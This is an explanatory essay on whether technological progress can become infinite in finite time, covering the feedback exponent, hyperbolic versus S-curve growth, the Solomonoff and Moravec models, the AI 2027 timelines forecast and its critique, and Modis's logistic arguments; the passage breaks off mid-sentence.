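# Can technological change become effectively infinite, and why can S-curves look like takeoff?

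## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, usually artificial intelligence, improves so quickly that human life cannot carry on as before. Some of the mathematical models behind the idea, when extrapolated, reach an infinite rate of progress on a definite date. Sceptics answer that real growth follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply for a while and then levels off, and that the early part of an S-curve is easy to mistake for the start of runaway growth. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of using "exponential", "accelerating" and "infinite" loosely, though all three have exact meanings.

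The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved, for instance because its value goes to infinity. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not quote von Neumann directly, so his account is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant. Von Neumann himself wrote in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that technological evolution was still accelerating, but the crisis he described came from technology outgrowing the finite size of the earth.

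### Amounts, growth rates and doubling times

Suppose some measure of technology, X, stands at 100 and gains 3 in a year. Its absolute change is 3 a year, and its growth rate, which is the absolute change divided by the level, is 3% a year. If the growth rate stays constant, the absolute change increases as X grows, reaching 6 a year when X is 200.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten puts the doubling time at about 70 years for 1% growth and about 23 years for 3%. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, as it is in a savings account that earns 1%.

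Exponential growth can still take people by surprise. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of inventor Ray Kurzweil's best-known book on the subject (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when less than 1% of the water is covered and returns to find the whole lake covered. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, so the lake fills within weeks even though the doubling time has not changed.

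Kurzweil uses the phrase "knee of the curve" for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection, observing that an exponential always seems to shoot up to infinity at the present moment, whenever one draws the chart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere but held that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, with far larger effects. The threshold therefore depends on the world the technology acts on and cannot be located from the shape of the curve.

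### The feedback exponent

One equation covers most of the growth processes at issue:

dX/dt = gX^φ

The constant g sets the pace. The feedback exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly the present level of X helps to produce more of it. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ−1), and the three possible outcomes follow from whether φ−1 is negative, zero or positive. Two economists, Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, set out the full solution, where X₀ is the level at the start:

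X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ)) if φ is not one, and X(t) = X₀e^(gt) if it is.

If φ is below one, the growth rate falls towards zero as X rises, but X still eventually passes every level. At φ = 0, for example, X grows by the same amount every year. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, complain that economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation, although a continuous range of growth paths lies between the two. They fitted these paths to post-war income per head in a sample of rich countries and found a very close match, with values equivalent to φ = 0.83 for the United Kingdom and −0.43 for Germany. They do not claim that these paths describe the data better than a model in which the economy settles into exponential growth.

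If φ is exactly one, growth is exponential, and X is finite at every date however far ahead.

If φ is above one, the growth rate rises with X, and growth is hyperbolic. The term in square brackets then shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

t* = X₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1)),

at which point X is infinite. It may seem odd that infinity should arrive on a date instead of merely "in the end". Take X₀ = 1, g = 2% a year and φ = 2. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and each later one half as long as the one before. That series has infinitely many terms and adds up to 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With φ = 1.5 each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last and the total is 100 years. With φ = 1.1 the figure is 93% and the total is 500 years.

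| φ | X after 25 years | X after 49 years | X after 99 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 10,000 | 100 years |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50 | – | 50 years |

All five processes begin at X = 1 with a growth rate of 2%, and for a generation they look much alike. (The φ = 2 curve is a hyperbola, which gives hyperbolic growth its name; Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population in 1960.)

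The initial growth rate is gX₀^(φ−1), so the time to infinity, t*, is one divided by the product of that growth rate and φ−1. This time does not depend on the units of X.

The economist Robert Solow used essentially this rule against some of his colleagues in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He imagined a country that invests a tenth of its output and has a capital stock about as large as a year's output, so its capital grows by about 10% a year. He then assumed very slightly increasing returns, with an exponent of 1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output. Statisticians might never detect such a small departure from strict proportion. Since 1 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 200, "a country like Germany or France" would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

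Solow did not expect this to happen. He was criticizing a class of growth models that work only if the exponent is exactly one. Growth fades if the exponent is a little below one, and output explodes if it is a little above. On Solow's numbers, an explosion a million years away would require an exponent of 1.00001, which nobody could tell from one, so defenders of the models can't argue that it might be that far off. Forecasting a singularity from a fitted curve is unreliable for the same reason. The date depends on how far φ exceeds one, so a small error in φ moves it by centuries.

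Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg gives two examples close to the border between growth that does and growth that doesn't. If dX/dt equals X(1 + log X), the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the resulting double exponential growth has doubling times that shrink forever but never reach zero. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite at a finite date. So even strong evidence that the growth rate is rising doesn't settle whether there will be a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil claims exponential and often double exponential growth for technology, neither of which contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. He also reads the remark that Ulam reported as a statement about exponential progress.

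Hakenes and Irmen reject a model that gives an infinite value, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also run the equation backwards and find that, with φ below one, knowledge starts from nothing at a finite date in the past. In the φ = 0.5 row of the table, that date is 100 years before the start. Only φ = 1 passes both tests, and they think nobody should rely on the coincidence of an exact value. Groth and colleagues reject the backward test because a pattern of growth may belong to one historical epoch and its institutions. Sandberg rejects the forward test on similar grounds. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as marks of where the theories stop applying. Sandberg's position seems better, because an equation can fit two centuries of data and still fail in the last decade before its infinite date. The equation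 is certain to fail, but it contains no information about when, which is the important question.

### The S-curve

The standard S-curve, or logistic curve, adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

Here the growth rate is r(1 − X/K). When X has reached 1% of its ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of r, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90% of r. The factor 1 − X/K, which eventually stops growth, is present from the beginning, but it is close to one while X is small, so the early part of the curve is nearly exponential.

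With X₀ = 1, a ceiling of 100 and r = 2% a year, an S-curve reaches 9.2 after 115 years, while a pure exponential with the same X₀ and r reaches 10. After 230 years, the S-curve is at 50 and the exponential is at 99. Over the next 230 years, the S-curve not quite doubles, while the exponential grows by another factor of 99.

Absolute growth peaks when X is half the ceiling, K. The right-hand side of the equation is zero when X is zero, because there is nothing to grow, and zero again when X equals K, because there is no room left. Between those points it forms a symmetrical parabola, so its maximum is at K/2. Absolute growth there is rK/4, or half a unit a year in the example. This is the inflection point. The growth rate, however, falls from the start and has dropped to half of r by the inflection point. Before the midpoint, someone looking at yearly gains can therefore correctly report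 that progress is speeding up, while someone looking at percentages on the same S-curve can correctly report that it is slowing down.

Kurzweil's lily pad parable illustrates S-shaped growth as much as exponential growth. It ends when the pads have covered the lake, and they cannot double an eighth time because there is no open water left.

Sandberg applies the logistic equation to knowledge. K, the ceiling, then stands for everything there is to find out, and discovery slows because the remaining facts get harder to reach. Whether knowledge has such a ceiling is an open question, and even a real ceiling could move. Sandberg describes a model by Andrey Korotayev in which population grows logistically toward a ceiling proportional to technology, while technology grows at a rate proportional to population times technology. If technology were constant, population would follow an ordinary S-curve.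 Together, the two equations give hyperbolic growth, with population becoming infinite at a finite date. An S-curve in the process therefore rules out such growth only if its ceiling stays fixed or rises slowly enough.

### What "infinite" can mean

By Sandberg's count, writers use "technological singularity" in nine ways:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's term for machines that design ever better machines
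- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon past which nobody can foresee events, one of the senses in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which popularised the word
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection ends in crisis
- the inflection point of a large S-curve
- infinite progress, meaning a rate that goes to infinity in finite time

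The inflection point is an odd entry on this list because it places the singularity at the moment when change starts to slow down. Infinite progress is the only one of the nine meanings that requires a literal infinity, and Sandberg writes that "few, if any" hold it to be plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe. Sandberg also thinks the word has done harm by letting critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because of a meaning that almost nobody defends.

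It helps to separate three claims that all go under the name of infinite progress.

Technological change is *literally infinite* if the rate of progress has no finite value at some date. In the power-law equation, this requires φ to be above one and the equation to hold all the way to t*.

Technology can have *an unlimited total over unlimited time*, meaning that it eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. Exponential growth has this property, and so does every path with φ below one, even though its growth rate falls toward zero. An S-curve with a fixed ceiling does not. Solow distinguished this property from literal infinity by noting that exceeding any bound eventually is very different from doing so "before Christmas".

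Kurzweil expects growth rates that will "still be finite but so extreme" that they look like a rupture in history, at least to people without enhanced brains. In his reply to Kelly, he called discussions of infinity irrelevant and compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also accepts a finite limit on the intelligence that the universe can support, but suggests that its capabilities might appear infinite to us for all practical purposes.

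Whether a rate of change is too fast depends on who is dealing with it and what they are trying to do. Von Neumann's essay observes that human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors set most of the time scales on which society works. If a technology doubles in less time than a legislature needs to pass a law, the legislature cannot keep up with it, whether the curve is hyperbolic, exponential or the steep part of an S.

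In the φ = 2 example, growth becomes too fast for people to follow while X is still finite. The doubling time falls below one year in year 48, when X is 25, and below one day when X is about 9,000, with two days left to run. If a physical limit stops growth at X = 10, the doubling time never falls below two and a half years, and people may well adapt. If the limit is at X = 1,000,000, X still never becomes infinite, but the last stretch of growth is over before anyone can respond to it.

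Felten and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated this under the Princeton CITP post. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and thought virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano replied that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, but asked whether they could reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting limits, since most people would count a large enough rise as a singularity.

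## The argument that progress could reach infinity at a finite date

Felten knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity, which is a little surprising, because people had been writing down arguments for one since at least 1985. The shortest is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made it in 1996 and later became known for his warnings about advanced AI. He opens a later version of the essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), with the question behind the argument: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research?

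Suppose human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines of equal ability then take over their jobs. The first doubling still takes two years. But the machines now run on the faster hardware and get through two years of thinking in one calendar year, so the second doubling takes a year, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed becomes infinite four years after the machines take over. Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, this is the φ = 2 case from the previous section. (Yudkowsky hands out the new hardware only when a doubling is complete. If the machines benefit from every small improvement at once, four years shrinks to about 2.9.)

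The argument met immediate resistance on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. The economist Robin Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and wanted a more detailed argument for the doublings (Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*). Another post in the thread (1996) answered that they don't have to be the same, because extra speed is enough once machines match human intelligence. Leitl (1996), in another reply under the same title, thought computing was already in its "saturation zone", a judgment that was decades premature.

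Hanson's demand for detail was the best of these points. Speed reaches infinity at a finite date only if every part of the job speeds up along with the computers. If building and installing the new chips adds three months of calendar time to each doubling, however fast the designers think, the doublings take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months, six months and so on, but never less than three months. Speed then never reaches infinity, and growth settles into an exponential, with speed rising sixteenfold every year.

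In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and thought it "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to the 1998 pace. An engineer with a slow computer still has a human brain, so the series can't start until the researchers are machines. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so it would be unfair to treat the four-year figure as his present view.

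### Adding a budget

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, published a more careful version of the argument eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he started from the point when machines can do the work of computer scientists and asked what would happen if people kept buying them.

Let C be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machines, in units of what it would cost at the start to buy a second community as large as the first. Then

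C′ = Rx and (log x)′ = AC.

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as machines can be bought with the budget. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that x would double every four years when C = 1, as he thought it was doing in 1985, which gives A = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173.

To get rid of x, differentiate the first equation: C″ = Rx′ = Rx·AC = AC·C′. The right-hand side is the derivative of AC²/2, so C′ must equal AC²/2 plus a constant. At the start C′ = R and C = 1, which fixes the constant and gives

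C′ = R + A(C² − 1)/2.

Once C is large, the squared term dominates and the feedback exponent is again 2.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that matching the community would take 10,000 such machines, for a total of $100 billion. As prices kept halving, that total would fall to $100 million after forty years. Based on hardware alone, his starting point was therefore 2025, and R = 0.1 meant spending $10 million a year.

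| R | Yearly spending | Years to infinity | Solomonoff's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.52 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.38 | 21.51 |

The third column comes from integrating the equation directly. Solomonoff's own figures, which Sandberg repeats, are slightly too high, but a difference of a tenth of a year doesn't affect his argument.

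Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date of infinite progress by only 17 years. Human researchers keep making computing cheaper whatever the budget, so even a small budget eventually buys a great many machines, and only a budget of zero prevents progress from becoming infinite. Each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long human researchers alone need to make computing ten times cheaper.

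With R = 0.1, the community takes 9.8 years to grow tenfold, about one more year to reach a hundredfold, and another six weeks to reach infinity. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" but expected a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years. Even that requires the price of computing to fall very fast. When C reaches 100, the price is halving every two weeks, and a dollar buys roughly 8,700 times as much computing as it did at the start. Solomonoff identified the continuing fall in cost as the critical assumption. He expected upcoming technologies to provide several more orders of magnitude, but admitted that he had only faith in past performance for anything after that. His factor of 100 already depends on that faith, because it needs nearly four orders of magnitude on top of the three that it takes to reach the starting point.

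In an afterthought he conceded that his price for a brain's worth of hardware might be too low by a factor of three to ten. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human colleagues have to talk to each other. If doubling a machine's size more than doubles the research it does, the feedback is stronger than in his equations.

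### How little feedback is enough

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected that machines more intelligent than people would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He gave no equations for this, but the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied some.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. He assumed V = e^W because the gains from independent innovations multiply. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the computing done in a given space together give a factor of four. If a fixed number of humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers contribute as well, dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), becomes infinite at t = 0.

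People would have very little warning that the infinite date was near. If humans alone would double computer speed every two years, computers on Moravec's curve are only 3% faster than under Moore's law ten years before the infinite date. They are a third faster four years before it and twice as fast two years before it.

Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. He tried weaker assumptions and unexpectedly still found a singularity when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, and then with its fourth root. He also found one with V = W², which he justified by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. In that case W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Growth became an ordinary exponential only when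 he weakened the assumption to V = W.

If dx/dt = f(x), growing from x to x + dx takes a time dx/f(x), and x reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when these times have a finite total, as they do for Yudkowsky's doublings. The total is finite if f(x) is any power of x above the first. It is narrowly infinite for the growth law x(1 + log x), which produces the double exponential of the previous section. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) multiplied this law by 1 + log(1 + log x) and got a triple exponential, which is still finite on every date. Another layer of logarithms gave a quadruple exponential. But if the log-log factor is raised to a power even slightly above one, x again reaches infinity at a finite date.

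Kurzweil's model of computing power does not reach infinity at a finite date. In the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he makes computing power proportional to knowledge (W) and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power, which gives an exponential. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources that society spends on computing. Since he takes these to grow exponentially too, the result is a double exponential. In the same appendix, he remarks that even the "modest" dW/dt = W² leads to a singularity. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said a power above one was hard to justify theoretically. He preferred a growth rate of W log W, by analogy with the internet, whose value to each user he took to grow with the logarithm of the number of users.

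Kurzweil stopped there because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the trends so far fit a double exponential. Neither reason is convincing. Finite matter rules out an endless double exponential just as surely, since that curve would also eventually pass any physical limit. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Measured at equally spaced dates, doubling times shrink by a constant factor in a double exponential and by a constant amount in hyperbolic growth. Taken at face value, a fall from three years to two to one fits the hyperbolic pattern, though three rounded numbers aren't enough to settle the question.

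Sandberg also objects that Kurzweil assumes the resources for computing grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge, when a more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and could spend more on computers. If knowledge has any such effect on resources, the solutions to Kurzweil's equations also become infinite at a finite date.

### A fixed cut per doubling

The same mathematics also appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The scenario relied partly on a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) based one version of the model on the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes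 with a stated probability. They started from 15 minutes at 80% success, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" future in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The doublings therefore take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. These add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, at which point the time horizon is infinite. Any fixed percentage cut in each successive doubling time also gives a finite date, equal to the first doubling time divided by the cut. The 10% cut here corresponds to the previous section's hyperbolic growth with φ of about 1.15.

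The shrinking doublings also make the forecast less sensitive to how good the AI has to be. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of work, and Lifland thought ten years, which is 80 times as long. With a constant doubling time, AI would reach Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's, compared with less than eight months on the superexponential path.

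Lifland and Jurkovic chose this curve because they suspected that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't, so that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less progress than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. They added the effect of AI speeding up AI research separately. An infinite horizon would then not require infinite intelligence, because a finite system would have one if it could be relied on for tasks of every length.

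In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal worked out the formula for the curve, which the write-up did not include, and pointed out that the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. Under the formula, an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029, and the result for 2030 is a complex number.

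titotal accepted that this need not be fatal. The curve could be a decent approximation over a short period, and the model did switch to another method once the AI reached the threshold. But "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves, and titotal could find no good evidence for this one. The apparent speed-up in 2024 and 2025 rested on a few data points, and a single step up to a faster exponential would explain it equally well. The 10% figure was among the most influential numbers in the model, yet the forecasters had attached no uncertainty to it. It implies that the step from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as long as the step from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds even for people, and doubted it more for language models, which have far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from.

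Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to drop one of the weaker arguments for the curve. A revised version of his model let the size of the cut vary, and his median date by this method had already moved from 2027 to 2029 in a May update. The forecasters wrote in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points had been useful in building the model's successor, and they defended publishing a flawed model because it let others see and improve on their reasoning. An outsider took a similar view in *The practical value of flawed models*, despite having set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code.

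The forecasters answered the nanosecond test by saying that they had chosen their numbers with the current horizon in mind, and would have thought such a steep curve much less likely from a lower starting point. That's fair, but it means the 10% is a guess about one stretch of the curve and can't be relied on at the far end, where the curve reaches infinity.

The successor came out in December 2025, and AI Futures Project, the group behind both models, kept a superexponential trend among its default assumptions. The group now argued more generally that if an AI system will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, the trend in time horizons has to reach infinity in finite time. One reader, a physicist, objected that such curves are "unphysical".

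The inference holds, because on the day such a system exists, its time horizon is infinite. But it doesn't establish how horizons would get there. They could double at a steady pace for years and then jump. One can also reject the premise without being a pessimist about AI. Perhaps AI will eventually be able to do tasks of any given length, but will never reach a day when it can do tasks of every length. Solow's distinction between exceeding every bound eventually and doing so "before Christmas" applies here too.

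### What the infinite date is for

Solomonoff remarked that when infinities like his occur in science, they usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. Sandberg makes the same point by comparing the models with theories of gravity, and it has become their standard defence. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, go further. They fitted curves that run to infinity to data on world population, economic output and financial markets, and they hold that such a singularity foreshadows an abrupt change of regime. In their view, more innovation of the familiar kind cannot avert the change, because it adds to the growth that leads to it. The mathematics doesn't support a claim this strong. If an equation must fail by a certain date, something has to change by then, but the change could be a gradual slowdown that hardly anyone notices.

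The infinite date is still useful because the equation can't hold past it. On AI 2027's superexponential path, the 45 months run out around the end of 2028. By then, either doubling times will have stopped shrinking at that rate or AI will be able to handle tasks of any length.

Solomonoff's equations predicted that shortly before the date when they reached infinity, the scientific community would be 100 times as large as the one he knew. To picture this, he listed developments from the previous century, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

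## The argument that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve

Critics think the flaw in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations is that nothing in them can slow growth down. All growth depends on something, such as empty land or customers who haven't bought the product yet, and slows as that runs out. The argument is strong partly because it doesn't require knowing what the limit is.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst turned the idea into an equation in 1838. The bibliography entry *Verhulst, Pierre François* calls it the simplest model of a growing population with an upper limit to its size. In a second paper in 1845, Verhulst introduced the name "logistic" and changed the equation so that growth is purely exponential for a definite time before the limit begins to slow it. Data from that exponential period show no sign of the limit, whereas early data in the 1838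 version show a faint one.

The equation attracted little notice until 1920, when Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University derived it independently and fitted it to United States census data. Their curve levelled off at about 197 million people, a total the country passed in the late 1960s.

In the logistic equation, growth is proportional both to what has already grown, X, and to the room left to grow, K − X. A rumour might spread this way through a village of 1,000 people. When ten have heard it, almost everyone they tell is hearing it for the first time, so the number who know it doubles at a steady pace. When 500 have heard it, about half the people they tell already know. When 990 have heard it, the rumour spreads slowly because only ten people are left to tell, even though nearly everyone can pass it on.

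### Price and the saturation of science

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, applied the S-curve to science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that measures of its size had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton. He also remarked, in an often-quoted line, that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. Steady exponential growth produces a share like this at every date, so it isn't a sign of exceptional times. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, seven-eighths of all scientists up to any given date started work in the preceding 45 years.

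Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, traced the growth in the number of scientific papers to the way papers build on earlier ones. An average paper is cited about once a year, and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones. Every 12 existing papers therefore lead to one new paper each year, or about 8% annual growth.

People and money limit the growth of science. Science had grown by five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), and Price thought it could not grow by another two, since there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He exaggerated a little. The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the labour force, so a hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every worker. His conclusion still holds, and at the old doubling rate science would have reached that impossible size in less than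 a century.

Price believed that the bend had already begun. In the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, scientific manpower and literature had fallen increasingly short of the old trend since about 1950. He also believed that growth takes about three doubling times to go from free to saturated, however high the ceiling, which in this case meant 30 to 45 years. The logistic equation roughly supports this. For example, the growth rate falls from 87% of its original value to 45% in three doubling times. Once growth has visibly slowed, most of the slowdown follows quickly, even if the ceiling is very high.

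Price predicted that the exponential growth of scientific papers would end, but Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article that Digital Scholarship excerpted, concluded that the number of publications still appeared to be growing exponentially. Price had partly allowed for this in 1965, because he expected science in developing countries to keep the world total doubling as before. His argument established that a ceiling exists, which is much easier than establishing when growth will reach it.

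Exponential growth can also give way to linear growth, which has no ceiling. In 1951, Price looked at papers on the theory of determinants, a branch of mathematics. The number of papers doubled about every 12 years from 1760 until 1880, then rose by a roughly steady amount each year (the φ = 0 case). So even if no exponential lasts forever, it doesn't follow that every exponential is part of an S-curve.

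### Modis's table

The most committed defender of the stronger claim is Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurist who estimates that he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis accepts that explosions are exponential but insists that natural growth never is. He then tries to work out how much further a trend that still looks exponential can grow.

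His starting point is the gap between an S-curve and the exponential that it resembles early on. The two curves are

X = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))) and E = Ke^(r(t−t₀)),

where t₀ is the date of the S-curve's midpoint. Dividing the second by the first gives E/X = 1 + e^(r(t−t₀)), so the exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction e^(r(t−t₀)) of the S-curve's level. If p is the penetration, X/K, the same fraction equals p/(1−p). Call it d. Solving for p gives p = d/(1+d), and the ceiling is 1/p, or 1 + 1/d, times the present level.

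| Gap between the curves (d) | Penetration (p) | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 101 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 11.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 33.3% | 25% | 4 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

Modis's own table starts at 11.1%, and the first two rows here extend it downwards. (He describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the S-curve's current level. Measured against the ceiling, the gap at 13% penetration is less than 2%.)

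Modis expects most readers to agree that nobody could overlook a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve. The S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling when the gap is that large, and he concludes that the ceiling is about seven times today's level.

This is correct for a trend that has started to bend. For trends that haven't, which are the ones that worry people, the table gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If the data are good enough to reveal a 15% gap and show none, the ceiling must be more than 7.7 times the present level. If they could reveal a 1% gap and show none, it must be more than 101 times the present level. Better data that still showed no gap would raise the minimum further, and the table sets no maximum, so the ceiling could be a million times the present level. Modis himself writes at one point that "at least a 7-fold increase" remains, which correctly treats the figure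 as a minimum but doesn't reassure anyone worried about runaway growth.

The exponential in the table is the one that the S-curve approaches in the distant past, and nobody observes it directly. In practice, an analyst has to fit an exponential to the data, and the fitted curve will partly follow the S-curve's bend, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In Modis's example of American oil production, the exponential and S-curve fits diverged only when the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

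### The claim that nothing small matters

To set a maximum on further growth, Modis needs a separate claim, that a growth process below 10% of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society. He calls this stage "infant mortality" and compares it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. If he is right, anything that already has a serious impact has reached at least 10% of its ceiling and can grow to at most ten times its current level. After looking at oil production, transistors per chip and world population, he estimates that serious impact begins at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, and he raises the maximum to a factor of 14. He thinks growth of that size "would fall short of becoming alarming".

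In all three cases, the ceiling was itself a projection, so the percentages depend on the S-curves that Modis was trying to justify. World population is also a counterexample. Modis fits one S-curve to the twentieth century, which levels off at no more than about 10 billion people, and another to the population since the time of Christ, which reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He warns that the second ceiling could be off by 75%, but he doesn't dismiss it, and he cites a calculation that the earth could support a trillion people. He gives the penetration as 23%, but the six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of 1% of 1.75 trillion. That is far below the 10% line, yet humanity has plainly had a serious impact on its own society.

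The rule fails because impact depends on how big something is compared with the people it affects, not on how far it is from its ceiling. Modis comes close to conceding this in *There Will Be No Singularity*, a shorter version of the argument. He observes that a seedling a few centimetres tall might look unimaginably large to a cell in one of its roots, and calls the cell's point of view inappropriate, if not distorted. But if the question is whether people can cope with a technology, people are in the cell's position.

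Modis has a better argument for why ceilings should exist even where physics doesn't impose them. American deaths from car accidents rose exponentially until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades, although the number of cars kept increasing. He infers that society resists a trend that gets out of hand, often without anyone intending the result. He also expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before it reaches Kurzweil's ultimate limits, much as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators.

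This kind of resistance happens, but it takes time. Car deaths rose for about 25 years before they stabilised. If the steep part of a curve lasted only months, people would have little time to push back, so the argument is weakest against the kind of growth that singularity theorists describe.

### Twenty-eight milestones since the Big Bang

Modis also tried to measure the pace of change over the whole history of the universe. He collected 302 milestones from more than a dozen timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, some guesses of his own, and an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The dates formed clusters, which he reduced to 28 "canonical" milestones. The first was the Big Bang, and the last, dated 1995, combined the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used the same data for a central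 graph in *The Singularity Is Near*.

Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, so that

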